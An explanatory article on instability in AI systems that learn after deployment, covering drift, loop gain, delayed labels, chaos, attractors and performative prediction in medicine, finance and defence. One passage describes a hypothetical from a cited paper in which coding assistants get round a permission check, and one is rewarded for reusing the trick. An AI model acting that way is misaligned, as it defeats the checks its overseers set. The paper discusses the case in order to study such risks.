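# Instability in AI systems that keep learning after deployment in medicine, finance, defence and infrastructure

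## What it means for a deployed system to keep learning

Machine learning produces software whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. During training, an algorithm adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine which output follows from which input, until the outputs fit the examples well. Deployment begins when people start to rely on those outputs. Usually, training ends before deployment and the parameters then stay fixed. Some systems keep changing after deployment by refitting their parameters, storing memories, or retraining on the results of their own decisions. As with any device that corrects itself, the corrections may settle down or keep growing. This matters most where a mistake can kill or ruin someone, as in medicine, finance, defence and infrastructure.

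*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods by which language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce their own training data, grade their own answers and adjust themselves in response. It warns that in fields that tolerate little error, such a loop "can compound small errors into concrete harm before oversight intervenes". A patient may suffer because the loop reinforces a made-up diagnosis or dosage instead of correcting it, or a whole market may fall because many automated traders act on the same signals. The passage names clinical care and financial markets, but if the reasoning holds there, it should also hold for weapons and power grids.

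Yang and colleagues argue this but do not measure it, and two of the cases they cite offer less support than they appear to. One is the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated traders pulled out of the market under stress. The other is a health-care algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for medical need and so underserved Black patients. Both did large-scale harm, but a system whose parameters never change can do either kind, and by their account nothing in either case got worse from one update to the next.

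*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism more closely. Gong and colleagues imagine two coding assistants that find the same trick for getting round a permission check. One uses the trick and keeps no record of it. The other saves it as a reusable skill, gets a high score for finishing the task, and uses it again in later work. A model trained on that work may learn the trick as well. The initial failure is the same, but only the second assistant carries it forward. Gong and colleagues list six ways such risks appear, including error accumulation, where later updates build on earlier mistakes. They acknowledge that the safety experiments they cite do not necessarily show risk building up over successive updates. They say that showing cumulative harm requires examining the intermediate versions as well as the last one, which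 seems the right standard, though a demanding one.

### Locked, retrained and continuously learning

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a hospital uses software to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Delayed treatment increases the risk of death. The software calculates a risk score between 0 and 1 from the patient's temperature, heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory results, and alerts a nurse if the score exceeds a threshold. Engineers trained it on the records of past patients, which included whether sepsis occurred. This recorded outcome is the label, which the learning algorithm treats as the correct answer even when it is wrong, for example because a doctor missed a case.

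The hospital could keep a locked model, whose parameters do not change after release. The alert would then score a patient in five years as it would score the same patient today. The hospital could instead use periodic retraining, in which a team fits a new version to newer records every year or so, compares it with the old one, and replaces the old one if the new one does better. Or it could let the alert refit itself every Sunday night on the records of its own ward, with the new parameters going live on Monday morning without anyone deciding to release them. The alert would then be a continuously learning system, which is a deployed system whose behaviour keeps changing automatically in response to what it encounters in use. Each change to its parameters, or to any memory it stores, is an update.

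The last two arrangements differ in whether a person examines each new version before release. A team that examined and released a new version every week would still be doing periodic retraining. The Sunday-night alert updates without this check, and it does so 52 times a year, so a mistake has many more chances to pass from one version to the next.

*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes "self-learning" from "continuous learning", two terms that people often use interchangeably. Self-learning means that a system finds patterns in its training data without human supervision, which can happen entirely before release. Continuous learning means incremental training while the system is in operation. Neither implies the other. A language model that learned from unlabelled text and then shipped with fixed parameters is self-learning in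 this sense but does not learn continuously. The sepsis alert keeps learning in use, but from labels that doctors supplied, so it is not self-learning.

### Where the change is stored

A deployed system can also change while its parameters stay fixed. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts learning systems into three groups according to where the change occurs.

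The current session holds what a system learns for the shortest time. A language model works from a "context window", the text in front of it, and every turn of a conversation adds to that text. Later answers therefore depend on earlier turns, but the effect disappears when the session ends. An external store lasts longer. Examples are a chatbot's memory of a particular user, or a file of notes and procedures that an agent (a model that can act through software tools) writes today and consults next month. A system can also store what it learns in its parameters, which is where the sepsis alert keeps everything it learns. One system can use all three, and the stored memories or changed parameters can belong to a single user or be shared by everybody.

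The system's internal state after turn $t$ of session $s$, written $z_{s,t}$, includes the text so far, the stored notes and the parameters. The system draws its response to an input $x$ from the distribution $p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x)$. Pacchiardi and colleagues call a system frozen if it has none of the three mechanisms. In that case $z_{s,t} = z_{0,0}$ for all $s$ and $t$, so the same question has the same distribution of possible answers on release day and a year later, whoever asks it. A locked model need not be a frozen system, since a chatbot with a memory still changes even though its parameters are locked. Pacchiardi and colleagues also exclude new releases by the developer, because they are concerned with automatic adaptation to experience, which new releases lack. This separates periodic retraining from continuous learning, as above.

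If a system's state can change after deployment, two copies of the same product can become different products. Fernández Llorca and colleagues raise this as a legal difficulty because a certificate covers a specific version of a system under safety rules, and copies used in different settings may diverge after certification.

Where a system stores a change also affects how hard the change is to undo. Closing a session discards its contents. Deleting a bad note may not remove everything derived from it, because agents summarise and combine their notes, which Gong and colleagues point out can hide where a given skill came from. Changes to parameters are harder still to undo, because a learned change may spread across very many numbers and alter behaviour on tasks unrelated to the examples that produced it.

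### Why people want adaptation

Many locked models get worse over time because the conditions they were fitted to change. The change can take two forms. Data drift is a change in the inputs, as when a hospital opens a geriatric unit and the patients on the ward are suddenly older. Concept drift is a change in the relation between the inputs and the correct answer. For example, a new virus might cause fever and rapid breathing without sepsis, or the hospital might adopt a different definition of sepsis, so that the same readings now go with a different label. If $x$ is the inputs and $y$ is the label, data drift changes $P(x)$ and concept drift changes $P(y \mid x)$. Staff can spot data drift by watching the inputs alone, but concept drift is harder to catch because it shows up only when the labels come in, which may be weeks after the patient has gone home.

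The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives clinical examples of how training data can differ from the data a system meets in use, such as differences in patient populations, hospital protocols and makes of equipment. Models trained on images from particular MRI scanners lose accuracy on images from other machines. The volume also describes a racing drone whose controller had learned by trial and error. It beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions easily beat such drones when the track was altered slightly.

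Two other reasons for letting a system learn after deployment have less to do with drift. The first is that it can adapt to a single user or hospital ward. The second is that expert labels are expensive, which is a large part of why Yang and colleagues want models that improve without them.

How quickly do models go stale if nobody touches them? Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tried to measure this with four standard kinds of model (a penalised linear regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network) on 32 datasets. The datasets covered weather in Basel, patient delays in four outpatient facilities, flight delays at 15 American airports and the closing prices of 11 large American stocks. Vela and colleagues kept only datasets without abrupt jumps, and only models that explained roughly 70 to 90% of the variation in the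 outcome at the time of training. Then they simulated deployments, 20,000 of them: choose a random date $t_0$, train on the year before it, and test on data from $dT$ days later. Their yardstick was the ratio of the later error to the error at the start,

$$E_{rel}(dT) = \frac{MSE(t_0 + dT)}{MSE(t_0)},$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. A value of 1 means as good as new, and 2 means that the error has doubled. Of the 128 pairs of model and dataset, 91% degraded with age.

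The 91% figure covers everything from a slow rise in error to sudden breakdown after a long period of good performance. It does not separate data drift from concept drift, because Vela and colleagues use "concept drift" loosely for any change in the statistics of the data. The choice of model also mattered. On one dataset, a neural network broke down after performing well for a year, while linear regression stayed accurate. Most importantly, the models were not updated after training, so the result is a reason to update models but not evidence about what updating does to them, including whether it leads to runaway learning.

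In a side result, Vela and colleagues refitted a linear model of patient waiting times on a sliding three-month window and found that the weight on patients' average age was positive in some periods, negative in others and sometimes close to zero. The weights in a sepsis alert that refits itself on a short stretch of recent records could plausibly vary in the same way. Vela and colleagues also warn that automatic retraining can fail to converge or can erase what the model learned earlier, and they describe the choice between retraining and not retraining as one "between two evils".

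A more recent test suggests milder ageing. *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures* (2026) describes small language models that were trained to identify neck fractures in radiology reports from 2017 and tested on reports from 2018 to 2022. Over those years, the patients' ages, the share of patients with fractures, and the length and vocabulary of the reports all shifted. The researchers scored the models in 90-day windows using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed fractures and false alarms. With standard training, a model with about one billion parameters averaged 0.615 with a standard deviation of 0.100 between windows, while a model four times the size averaged 0.871 with a deviation of 0.062. The deviations show how much the scores varied between windows, not whether they declined steadily. A better training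 method raised the smaller model's average to 0.750 without any newer data, so at least some of the apparent need for updates may be a need for a better initial model.

### How common each kind is today

Medical AI devices on the market are generally locked, according to *AEGIS* (2026), a proposal for supervising adaptive medical AI. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, under rules by which a device is expected to stay largely unchanged in use. Some manufacturers have an approved plan that lets them make listed changes without a fresh application. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports a count by Patryk Dabek and colleagues in which 43 of 794 AI devices authorised between 2023 and 2025, or 5.4%,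 had such a plan. Other manufacturers can still apply anew for each change, so this is not the share of devices that are ever retrained. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (2026) describes how the developers of Fibresolve, a program for diagnosing lung disease, retrained it under such a plan and held the new version to the original's accuracy targets. Some software that advises clinicians falls outside the FDA's definition of a device, so the official count may miss alerts like the invented one. The count also can't be used to judge practice in banks, armies or power companies, which work under other rules. For infrastructure, the National Academies describe uses from rerouting traffic to anticipating electricity demand, but largely as potential benefits, so their account doesn't show how many controllers learn while in use. General-purpose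 language models are used in all four settings. Pacchiardi and colleagues find that learning within a session and memory features are already in wide use in these models, while changing a model's parameters after deployment is still a research topic.

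## What makes a learning system unstable, and not merely wrong or out of date

Suppose the sepsis alert learns from a few mislabelled records and starts to overestimate every patient's risk by a tenth of a percentage point. Over the following weeks, updates on newer records might correct this error, leave it unchanged or make it larger. The alert is dynamically unstable if small errors grow from update to update, or swing back and forth without dying out. This can happen while its predictions are still accurate, and a stable alert can be badly wrong, so accuracy today does not show whether the alert is stable.

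### Updates as a rule applied over and over

Let $z_t$ be the state of a system (its parameters and stored memory) after update $t$. The next update combines this state with some new data $D_t$:

$$z_{t+1} = F(z_t, D_t).$$

In the simplest case, the data are the same whatever the system does. In a feedback loop, they depend on the state, so $D_t = D(z_t)$. For example, an alert may prompt treatment that changes which patients go on to develop sepsis. A single rule, $z_{t+1} = G(z_t)$, then describes the learner and its surroundings together.

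A fixed point is a state $z^*$ with $G(z^*) = z^*$, so further updates leave it unchanged. It is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026), which concerns models that pass their internal state through the same layers repeatedly, gives the usual formal definition: for some distance $\epsilon > 0$, every state that starts closer than $\epsilon$ to the fixed point converges to it. For the sepsis alert, this would mean that if an engineer changed the parameters slightly, later updates would undo the change.

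Whether the system returns to its fixed point depends on the loop gain. Let $e_t = z_t - z^*$ be the distance from the fixed point. If the state is a single number and the distance is small, $e_{t+1} \approx k e_t$, where the loop gain $k$ is the slope of $G$ at the fixed point. The distance shrinks when $k$ is between −1 and 1. When $k$ is negative, each update overshoots and $e_t$ changes sign, so the system oscillates. The oscillation dies out for $k = -0.8$ and grows for $k = -1.1$. A real model can have millions of parameters, so $k$ becomes a matrix, and the system is stable only if every eigenvalue of that matrix (its gain along one direction) is smaller than 1 in size.

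Contraction is a stronger property. A rule is a contraction if, for some $k$ below 1,

$$|G(u) - G(v)| \le k\,|u - v| \quad \text{for all states } u \text{ and } v.$$

Any two states then move closer together at every update. Such a rule has exactly one fixed point and leads to it from any starting state, whereas a fixed point that is stable in the weaker sense attracts only nearby states.

### What the loop gain does to a small error

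Measured from the correct answer instead of from the fixed point, the error usually has a second part, because each update brings some fresh mistake $b$ of its own:

$$e_{t+1} = k e_t + b, \qquad e_t = k^t e_0 + b\,\frac{1-k^t}{1-k} \quad (k \neq 1).$$

With $k = 0.8$, the first term fades and the error settles at $b/(1-0.8) = 5b$. An alert that picks up 0.1 points of new error every week would settle at half a point of error. With $k = 1$, earlier error carries over unchanged, so the total grows by $b$ with each update, and the same alert would be 5.2 points off after a year of weekly updates.

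With $k = 1.1$, the error grows even without new mistakes. An initial error of 0.1% doubles about every seven updates and passes 10% after 49. That takes about a year for a system that updates weekly and about two days for one that updates hourly. If each update also adds a new error of 0.1%, the total passes 10% after 25 updates.

Growth of this kind is hard to see early on. After 24 updates with no new mistakes, the error is still just under 1%, so a hospital that notices only errors of at least one percentage point loses half of its time to react. Instability is even harder to detect from a single update, which turns 0.1% into 0.08% in the stable case and 0.11% in the unstable one. Ordinary variation between one week's patients and the next would probably hide the difference. These gains are illustrative, and estimating $k$ for a real alert would require records of many successive versions.

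The same rule gives a clean way to separate being unstable from being wrong. Take two copies of the alert that differ slightly and let each go through the same run of updates. If their errors are $e_t$ and $e'_t$, then

$$e_{t+1} - e'_{t+1} = k\,(e_t - e'_t).$$

The fresh mistake $b$ determines how wrong both copies are, but it cancels out of the gap between them, so $k$ alone determines whether that gap closes or widens.

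### Late labels

Late labels alone can destabilise a learner whose loop gain would otherwise keep it stable. If labels arrive without delay and each update removes a fraction $h$ of the error, then $e_{t+1} = (1-h)e_t$. The loop gain is $1-h$, and the learner is stable for any $h$ between 0 and 2. At $h = 1$ it removes the whole error in one update, and between 1 and 2 it overshoots but the error still shrinks towards zero.

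Now let the labels arrive $d$ updates late, so that each correction responds to the error of an earlier version:

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - h\,e_{t-d}.$$

Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$*, states the exact condition for this rule and credits it to Levin and May and to Kuruklis. The error dies out if and only if

$$0 < h < 2\cos\frac{d\pi}{2d+1}.$$

The bound comes from trying a solution of the form $e_t = z^t$, which turns the rule into $z^{d+1} - z^d + h = 0$. The error shrinks to zero when every root $z$, real or complex, has absolute value less than 1. This is true for small positive $h$, and as $h$ increases, a root first reaches absolute value 1 at the bound.

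The table below gives the limit for short delays. It also shows what happens to a learner with $h = 0.8$ whose error has been 1 for some time before the learner starts correcting it.

| Delay in updates | $h$ must stay below | Course of the error with $h = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | falls to 0.2, 0.04, 0.008 |
| 1 | 1 | swings to −0.76, then 0.55, then −0.38, and dies out |
| 2 | 0.618 | swings to −1.56, then 2.15, then −3.20, and keeps growing |

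With a delay of two, the learner subtracts 0.8 three times before the labels reflect its first correction. By then it has subtracted 2.4 from an error of 1, leaving an error of −1.4. The next labels still reflect its earlier, smaller errors, so it keeps moving in the wrong direction for a while and then swings back harder.

The delay that matters for stability is the number of updates, not days, before labels arrive. If labels take two weeks, they are two updates late for an alert that learns every Sunday, and the alert can correct up to 61.8% of its error at each update without becoming unstable. For an alert that learns every hour, the same labels are 336 updates late, and the limit falls to less than half of one per cent. Updating more often without getting labels sooner can therefore make a stable learner unstable, unless its corrections also become much smaller.

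The rule for a single number carries over to neural networks with millions of parameters that many computers train in parallel. *At Stability's Edge* (Giladi, Nacson and colleagues, 2019) derives the same threshold for these networks, in the equivalent form $2\sin\frac{\pi}{4d+2}$. Corrections arrive late in this setting because each computer works from slightly old parameters. The fraction $h$ is then the learning rate (the size of the training steps) multiplied by the curvature of the error surface in the direction where it curves most.

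They tested this on an image classifier. They first trained it without any delay for 10,000 passes through the data, until it had settled. Then they introduced a delay, changed the learning rate and watched whether the network left the solution it had reached. The largest learning rate at which it stayed there was inversely proportional to the delay, as the formula predicts. The same relation held in numerical calculations where the delay varied at random. Momentum, the common practice of carrying part of the last correction over into the next, further narrowed the range of stable learning rates.

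The experiment involved delays in computing and took place in a laboratory, so it supports the mathematics but does not show that late labels have ever destabilised a deployed model. In the same experiment, the network made the fewest mistakes on new images at learning rates slightly below the threshold. A team that tunes a learner purely for accuracy may therefore leave it with little margin if labels later arrive more slowly.

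The argument also requires the correction to respond to the error of an *old version* of the alert. If the alert keeps the readings of last month's patients and rescores them with its current parameters before correcting itself, it responds to its current error, and late labels only make its target out of date. But if the old version's alerts influenced what happened to those patients, rescoring does not remove that influence, and the delay can matter again.

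### Growing error without instability

On 25 February 1991 a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, traced the failure to the battery's clock. The computer counted time as a whole number of tenths of a second. To predict where a missile would appear next, it converted that count into a number with a fractional part, but its 24-bit registers made the conversion slightly imprecise. The error grew in proportion to how long the computer had been running.

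After one hour, the calculated time was wrong by 0.0034 seconds, which shifted the "range gate", the area of sky in which the radar searched for its target, by about 7 metres. After 8 hours the shift was 55 metres. After about 20 hours it reached 137 metres, which put the target outside the gate, and the system could no longer track it. The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours, and its gate was off by 687 metres.

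This is the case $k = 1$, with a new error of about 0.0034 seconds added every hour. The battery did not learn from experience, and nothing multiplied the error. Two batteries started together with clocks a hundredth of a second apart would still have been a hundredth of a second apart four days later. This is better described as accumulation than instability, and it shows that stability is not the only thing that matters over a long run.

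The Patriot failure at Dhahran also shows how people can miss a slow error when they assume a system will run only briefly. On 11 February, the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing a 20% shift of the range gate after 8 hours, but it assumed that other users did not run the system for that long. Ten days later, it warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number of hours. Restarting the battery took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock to zero. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

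A locked model in a changing world can also get steadily worse, as most did in the simulations by Vela and colleagues. Its parameters stay fixed ($z_{t+1} = z_t$), so the difference between the parameters of two slightly different copies never changes. Its error grows because the correct answers change. This rising error may look just like that of an unstable learner, but the locked model needs updating, whereas further updates make the unstable learner worse. Keeping a locked copy of an earlier version would help to tell the two apart, since a live system that deteriorates faster than its locked copy on the same patients is probably being made worse by its own updates.

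A stable learner can still be unsafe, because it can settle firmly on a wrong answer. Suppose that 10% of patients on the ward develop sepsis but doctors record only 8%. A learner that closes half the gap between its estimate and the recorded rate each week will settle at 8%. If an engineer sets the estimate to the true 10%, later updates will bring it back down to 8%, because the learner is stable by the definition above.

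*IGT-OMD* (2026), a paper on learning from delayed feedback, contains a worked version of this. Its update combines a delay of $\sigma$ steps with a constant push:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta C_0^2\,\theta_{t-\sigma} - \eta C_0\,\epsilon,$$

where $\theta$ is the parameter, $\eta$ the step size, $C_0$ a constant of the problem and $\epsilon$ a persistent error in an inner calculation. Without $\epsilon$ the parameter would settle at 0. With it, and with small enough steps, the parameter settles at $-\epsilon/C_0$. The step size has dropped out of this result, so more cautious learning brings the system to the same wrong place more slowly.

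### Other definitions of stability

Engineers who want to test a system in use often cannot compare two copies of it, and some have proposed definitions that need only one. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, define "AI dynamics stability" by how fast the system's behaviour is changing. Their measure is

$$D[t] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid X)_t \,\|\, P(Y \mid X)_{t-1}\big),$$

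where $P(Y \mid X)_t$ is the distribution of outputs for given inputs at time $t$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how far one distribution differs from another. The system is stable if $D[t+1] - D[t] \le 0$ at every step, apart from the moments when the circumstances themselves change. After a disturbance, in other words, each change in behaviour must be no larger than the one before.

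This definition is based on the method of the Russian mathematician Lyapunov, in which an engineer finds a quantity, something like the energy of a swinging pendulum, that is zero at rest and never increases. The definition is useful because it is based on behaviour, so nobody has to interpret millions of parameters. Ullrich and colleagues apply it only to systems whose memory changes in use. They class a locked model as "static", so it does not need the test. They also exclude ordinary transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, because they treat the text in front of such a model as an input and not a memory. Pacchiardi and colleagues instead treat the accumulated conversation as part of the system's state.

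The definition and the loop gain agree in the simplest cases. For a system that predicts a bell curve of fixed width around an estimate $m_t$, the divergence $D$ is proportional to $(m_t - m_{t-1})^2$. With no new mistakes, the steps, and therefore $D$, shrink when $k = 0.8$ and grow when $k = 1.1$. But when $k = 1$ and the estimate moves by the same amount at every update, $D$ never increases, so the definition counts the system as stable even though its error, like the Patriot clock's, grows without limit.

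In other cases the condition is too strict. The delayed learner with $h = 0.8$ and a delay of one has errors of 1, 0.2, −0.6, −0.76 and −0.28, so its steps have sizes 0.8, 0.8, 0.16 and 0.48. The increase from 0.16 to 0.48 breaks the condition, even though this learner does settle. The underlying problem is that $D$ measures speed, not distance from any resting point. The exemption for changing circumstances also makes the definition hard to apply on a hospital ward, where the mix of patients changes almost every day and there might be few moments left to test. The definition seems more useful for its driving examples, such as checking that a program predicting other vehicles' movements settles after something has briefly blocked its view.

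*Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (Or, 2026) defines stability by bounds instead. It studies agents that gather evidence with a search tool, and measures at each step the squared difference between the evidence an agent expected and the evidence it received. An agent is stable if this quantity and its recent average stay below fixed limits with high probability. This test is more forgiving than that of Ullrich and colleagues because it allows small fluctuations. The verdict depends heavily on the limits chosen, since any finite run stays below some limit. In the experiments, Or set the alarm at the 95th percentile of the values measured in normal running. The paper also states that stability in this sense does not imply that the agent's conclusions are correct.

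### Chaos and several attractors

The linear rule with $k = 1.1$ cannot hold forever, because a risk score cannot exceed 1. It describes errors only while they are small, and what comes afterwards depends on the rest of the update rule. A textbook example shows how varied the outcomes can be. Let $x$ be a number between 0 and 1 that follows

$$x_{t+1} = r\,x_t(1 - x_t).$$

The rule has a fixed point at $1 - 1/r$, and its loop gain there is $2 - r$. With $r = 2.8$ the gain is −0.8, and $x$ settles at about 0.64 after a few shrinking swings. With $r = 3.2$ the gain is −1.2, so nearby values move away from the fixed point, and $x$ ends up in a limit cycle, alternating between about 0.51 and 0.80. With $r = 4$ it typically never settles or repeats, and two runs that start a millionth apart are effectively unrelated after about 20 steps. Mathematicians call this chaos. It involves no randomness,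 since the rule determines every value exactly.

The Lyapunov exponent measures how quickly such runs separate. *Chaos in reason* (2026) describes it as the exponential rate at which two trajectories diverge from almost identical starts. If the gap between them is $\delta_0$ at first and $\delta_K$ after $K$ steps, the exponent over those steps is

$$\lambda_K = \frac{1}{K}\ln\frac{|\delta_K|}{|\delta_0|} \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\ln|k_t|,$$

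where $k_t$ is the gain at step $t$. The logarithm matters when the gain varies from one update to the next. If it alternates between 1.5 and 0.6, the average gain is 1.05, which looks unstable, but every pair of updates multiplies the gap by 0.9 and so the gap closes. A positive exponent is the mark of chaos, provided that the trajectory stays within bounds. (The linear rule with $k = 1.1$ has an exponent of about 0.095, but it simply runs away.)

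Chaos limits how far ahead a system can be predicted. With exponent $\lambda$ and starting error $\delta_0$, a forecast stays within a tolerance $\Delta$ for roughly $\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$ steps. In the example with $r = 4$, the error doubles at each step on average, so measuring the starting value ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 3.3 steps.

A different obstacle arises when a system has more than one attractor, which is a set of states towards which all nearby states evolve, such as a stable fixed point or a limit cycle. An attractor's basin is the set of starting states that lead to it. In a Hopfield network, an early model of memory that Pacchiardi and colleagues use as their illustration, each stored pattern is a fixed point with its own basin. Starting the network many times within one basin gives no information about the other basins.

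Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that either chaos or multiple attractors could cause attempts to predict a continuously learning system to fail. Forecasting depends on similar states and inputs leading to similar later behaviour, which doesn't hold in a chaotic system even if the forecaster knows the update rule perfectly. Mapping the behaviours a system can reach depends on test runs covering the possibilities, but a system with several attractors might behave well in every test and still have a basin of attraction that leads to bad behaviour.

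They consider both plausible. Parameters change on an error surface with many separate low points, any of which could act as an attractor. The surface also has saddle points and narrow valleys of a kind that other researchers associate with chaos. In a system with a memory, stored notes influence what it looks up later, which can reinforce those notes. Randomness does not remove the problem, because noisy systems also have Lyapunov exponents, but it may help a system escape from a shallow basin. The surroundings might steady a system, or users' reactions might deepen an attractor by rewarding the behaviour associated with it. An attacker could search for inputs that push a system into a bad basin, where it may remain long after the attack has ended.

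Direct evidence for these properties is patchy. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that extremely small disturbances early in a neural network's training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge towards different solutions. The effect faded quickly as training went on. This is somewhat reassuring about small updates to a trained model, but not conclusive, because new data can move the model into an unfamiliar state. For language models, *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists at least one exponent of this kind that nobody has yet measured.

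A language model that repeatedly receives its own output as input can behave in different ways, even though its parameters stay fixed and only the text changes. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, found that repeated paraphrasing drew the text towards a stable meaning, while repeated negation made it wander without any stable structure. The model was the same in both cases, so stability has to be judged for the whole loop and not only for the network inside it. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that successive paraphrasing leads to cycles rather than a single resting point, so there is no agreed description of even this simple task.

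Pacchiardi and colleagues also point out that a single pair of diverging trajectories is enough to demonstrate chaos, whereas ruling it out requires a guarantee that no region of the state space has this sensitivity, including regions that a deployed system might enter but no test has reached. Similarly, one run can reveal a new attractor, but no number of runs can prove that every attractor has been found.

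The point about ruling chaos out seems right, but the claim about demonstrating it needs some care, because two runs can separate without chaos. They may have started on either side of the boundary between two basins, or an unstable fixed point may have driven them apart. If a system chooses its outputs partly at random, two runs will also drift apart without any sensitivity to their starting points, unless the experimenter gives both the same random draws. A diverging pair is good evidence that prediction will be difficult from that starting point, but the experimenter needs longer runs to find out why.

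A global guarantee is sometimes possible. Proving that an update rule is a contraction, for example, rules out both chaos and a second attractor. Such a proof is feasible for simple learners with small, bounded corrections, but much harder for a large network whose outputs influence its own data. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend contractive rules as one way to build systems whose long-run behaviour people can forecast. They say that how often real systems are chaotic or have dangerous attractors is an empirical question. They also leave open whether anyone can design a general-purpose learning system free of both, because the evidence to decide it does not yet exist.

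## Learning from data that the system's own decisions have changed

When a bank's model predicts that a borrower will probably default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The next version of the model learns from the resulting loan records, so it partly learns the previous version's effects. Researchers call such predictions performative because they help cause or prevent what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) works out when repeated retraining converges in such a feedback loop. The mathematics is the same for periodic retraining and continuous learning, because having a person approve each new version does not change what the data contain.

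### A bank that retrains on its own loans

Suppose the bank works with a single number, its prediction $\theta_t$ of how many loans in 100 will default, and sets its interest rates accordingly. Ten would default if the prediction had no effect, and each predicted default adds another $s$ on average. The mean outcome is then $10 + s\theta_t$. The prediction with the smallest mean squared error is the mean, so retraining on enough loans gives

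$$\theta_{t+1} = 10 + s\,\theta_t.$$

The loop gain is $s$, and the fixed point is $10/(1-s)$.

| $s$ | Successive predictions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | rises and settles at 20 |
| −0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | swings and settles at 6.67 |
| 1.2 | 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 | diverges |

A negative $s$ could arise if the bank offered easier terms whenever it expected more defaults. With $s = 1.2$ the prediction passes 100 at the sixth retraining, which is impossible for a default rate, so the straight-line rule must stop holding before then. The loop might end with interest rates so high that nearly every borrower defaults, or with a bank that no longer lends.

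The problem is harder to see when $s = 0.5$. The bank predicts 20 defaults and 20 borrowers default, but half of them default because the bank acted on its prediction. An auditor who compared predictions with outcomes would find no fault. Further retraining would not change the model or reveal the problem either, because every new batch of loans matches the model's predictions.

A stable prediction can also be poor by the bank's own measure, prediction error. Suppose that a higher prediction makes outcomes more variable as well as higher, with a standard deviation equal to half the prediction. At the stable prediction of 20, the mean squared error is $10^2 = 100$. If the bank held its prediction at 10, the mean outcome would be 15 and the standard deviation 5. The prediction would be 5 below the mean outcome, but the mean squared error would be only $5^2 + 5^2 = 50$. *The Limitations of Model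 Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) proves a similar result for a simple regression problem, where retraining finds the best answer if the model shifts only the mean of the data but converges to a worse one if the model also changes their covariance.

Perdomo and colleagues therefore distinguish a performatively *stable* model, which is the best model for the data it produces, from a performatively *optimal* one, which has the lowest error once its effect on the data is counted. Their example is a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the prediction. With one choice of constants, the stable model predicts a 75% chance of heads on one kind of toss, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83% when the true chance is 77%. The exaggerated prediction moves the coin further from even odds, which makes the toss easier to predict and lowers the mean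 squared error from 0.188 to 0.183. A bank that did the same would reduce its prediction error by making some defaults more likely, so it is not obvious that anyone should want the optimal model.

### When retraining converges

The general result covers models with many parameters. When a model with parameters $\theta$ is in use, the data have distribution $D(\theta)$, and $G(\theta)$ is the model that fits those data best. Retraining follows the rule $\theta_{t+1} = G(\theta_t)$, and its behaviour depends on three constants.

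Sensitivity measures how strongly the data respond to the model. The data are $\varepsilon$-sensitive if

$$W_1\big(D(\theta), D(\theta')\big) \le \varepsilon\,\|\theta - \theta'\| \quad \text{for all } \theta, \theta',$$

where $W_1$, the earth mover's distance, is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other. The other two constants describe the loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction that training tries to minimise. It is $\beta$-smooth if its slope changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit of change in the parameters or in the data. It is $\gamma$-strongly convex if it is bowl-shaped everywhere, so that its slope rises by at least $\gamma$ for each unit of distance from the bottom.

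Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under these conditions,

$$\|G(\theta) - G(\theta')\| \le \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\theta - \theta'\|.$$

If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, retraining is a contraction and converges to a single stable model from any starting point. The quantity $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is an upper limit on the loop gain. For the bank, the loss $(y-\theta)^2$ has $\beta = \gamma = 2$, and $\varepsilon = |s|$, so the condition becomes $-1 < s < 1$, as in the table.

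The proof compares two models a distance $r$ apart, whose data differ by at most $\varepsilon r$. Because the loss is smooth, this difference can change the slope of the average loss at any point by at most $\beta\varepsilon r$. The model fitted to the second dataset sits where the slope is zero for that dataset, so the slope there for the first dataset is at most $\beta\varepsilon r$. Strong convexity means that the slope at a distance $q$ from the minimum is at least $\gamma q$, so the models fitted to the two datasets are at most $\beta\varepsilon r/\gamma$ apart.

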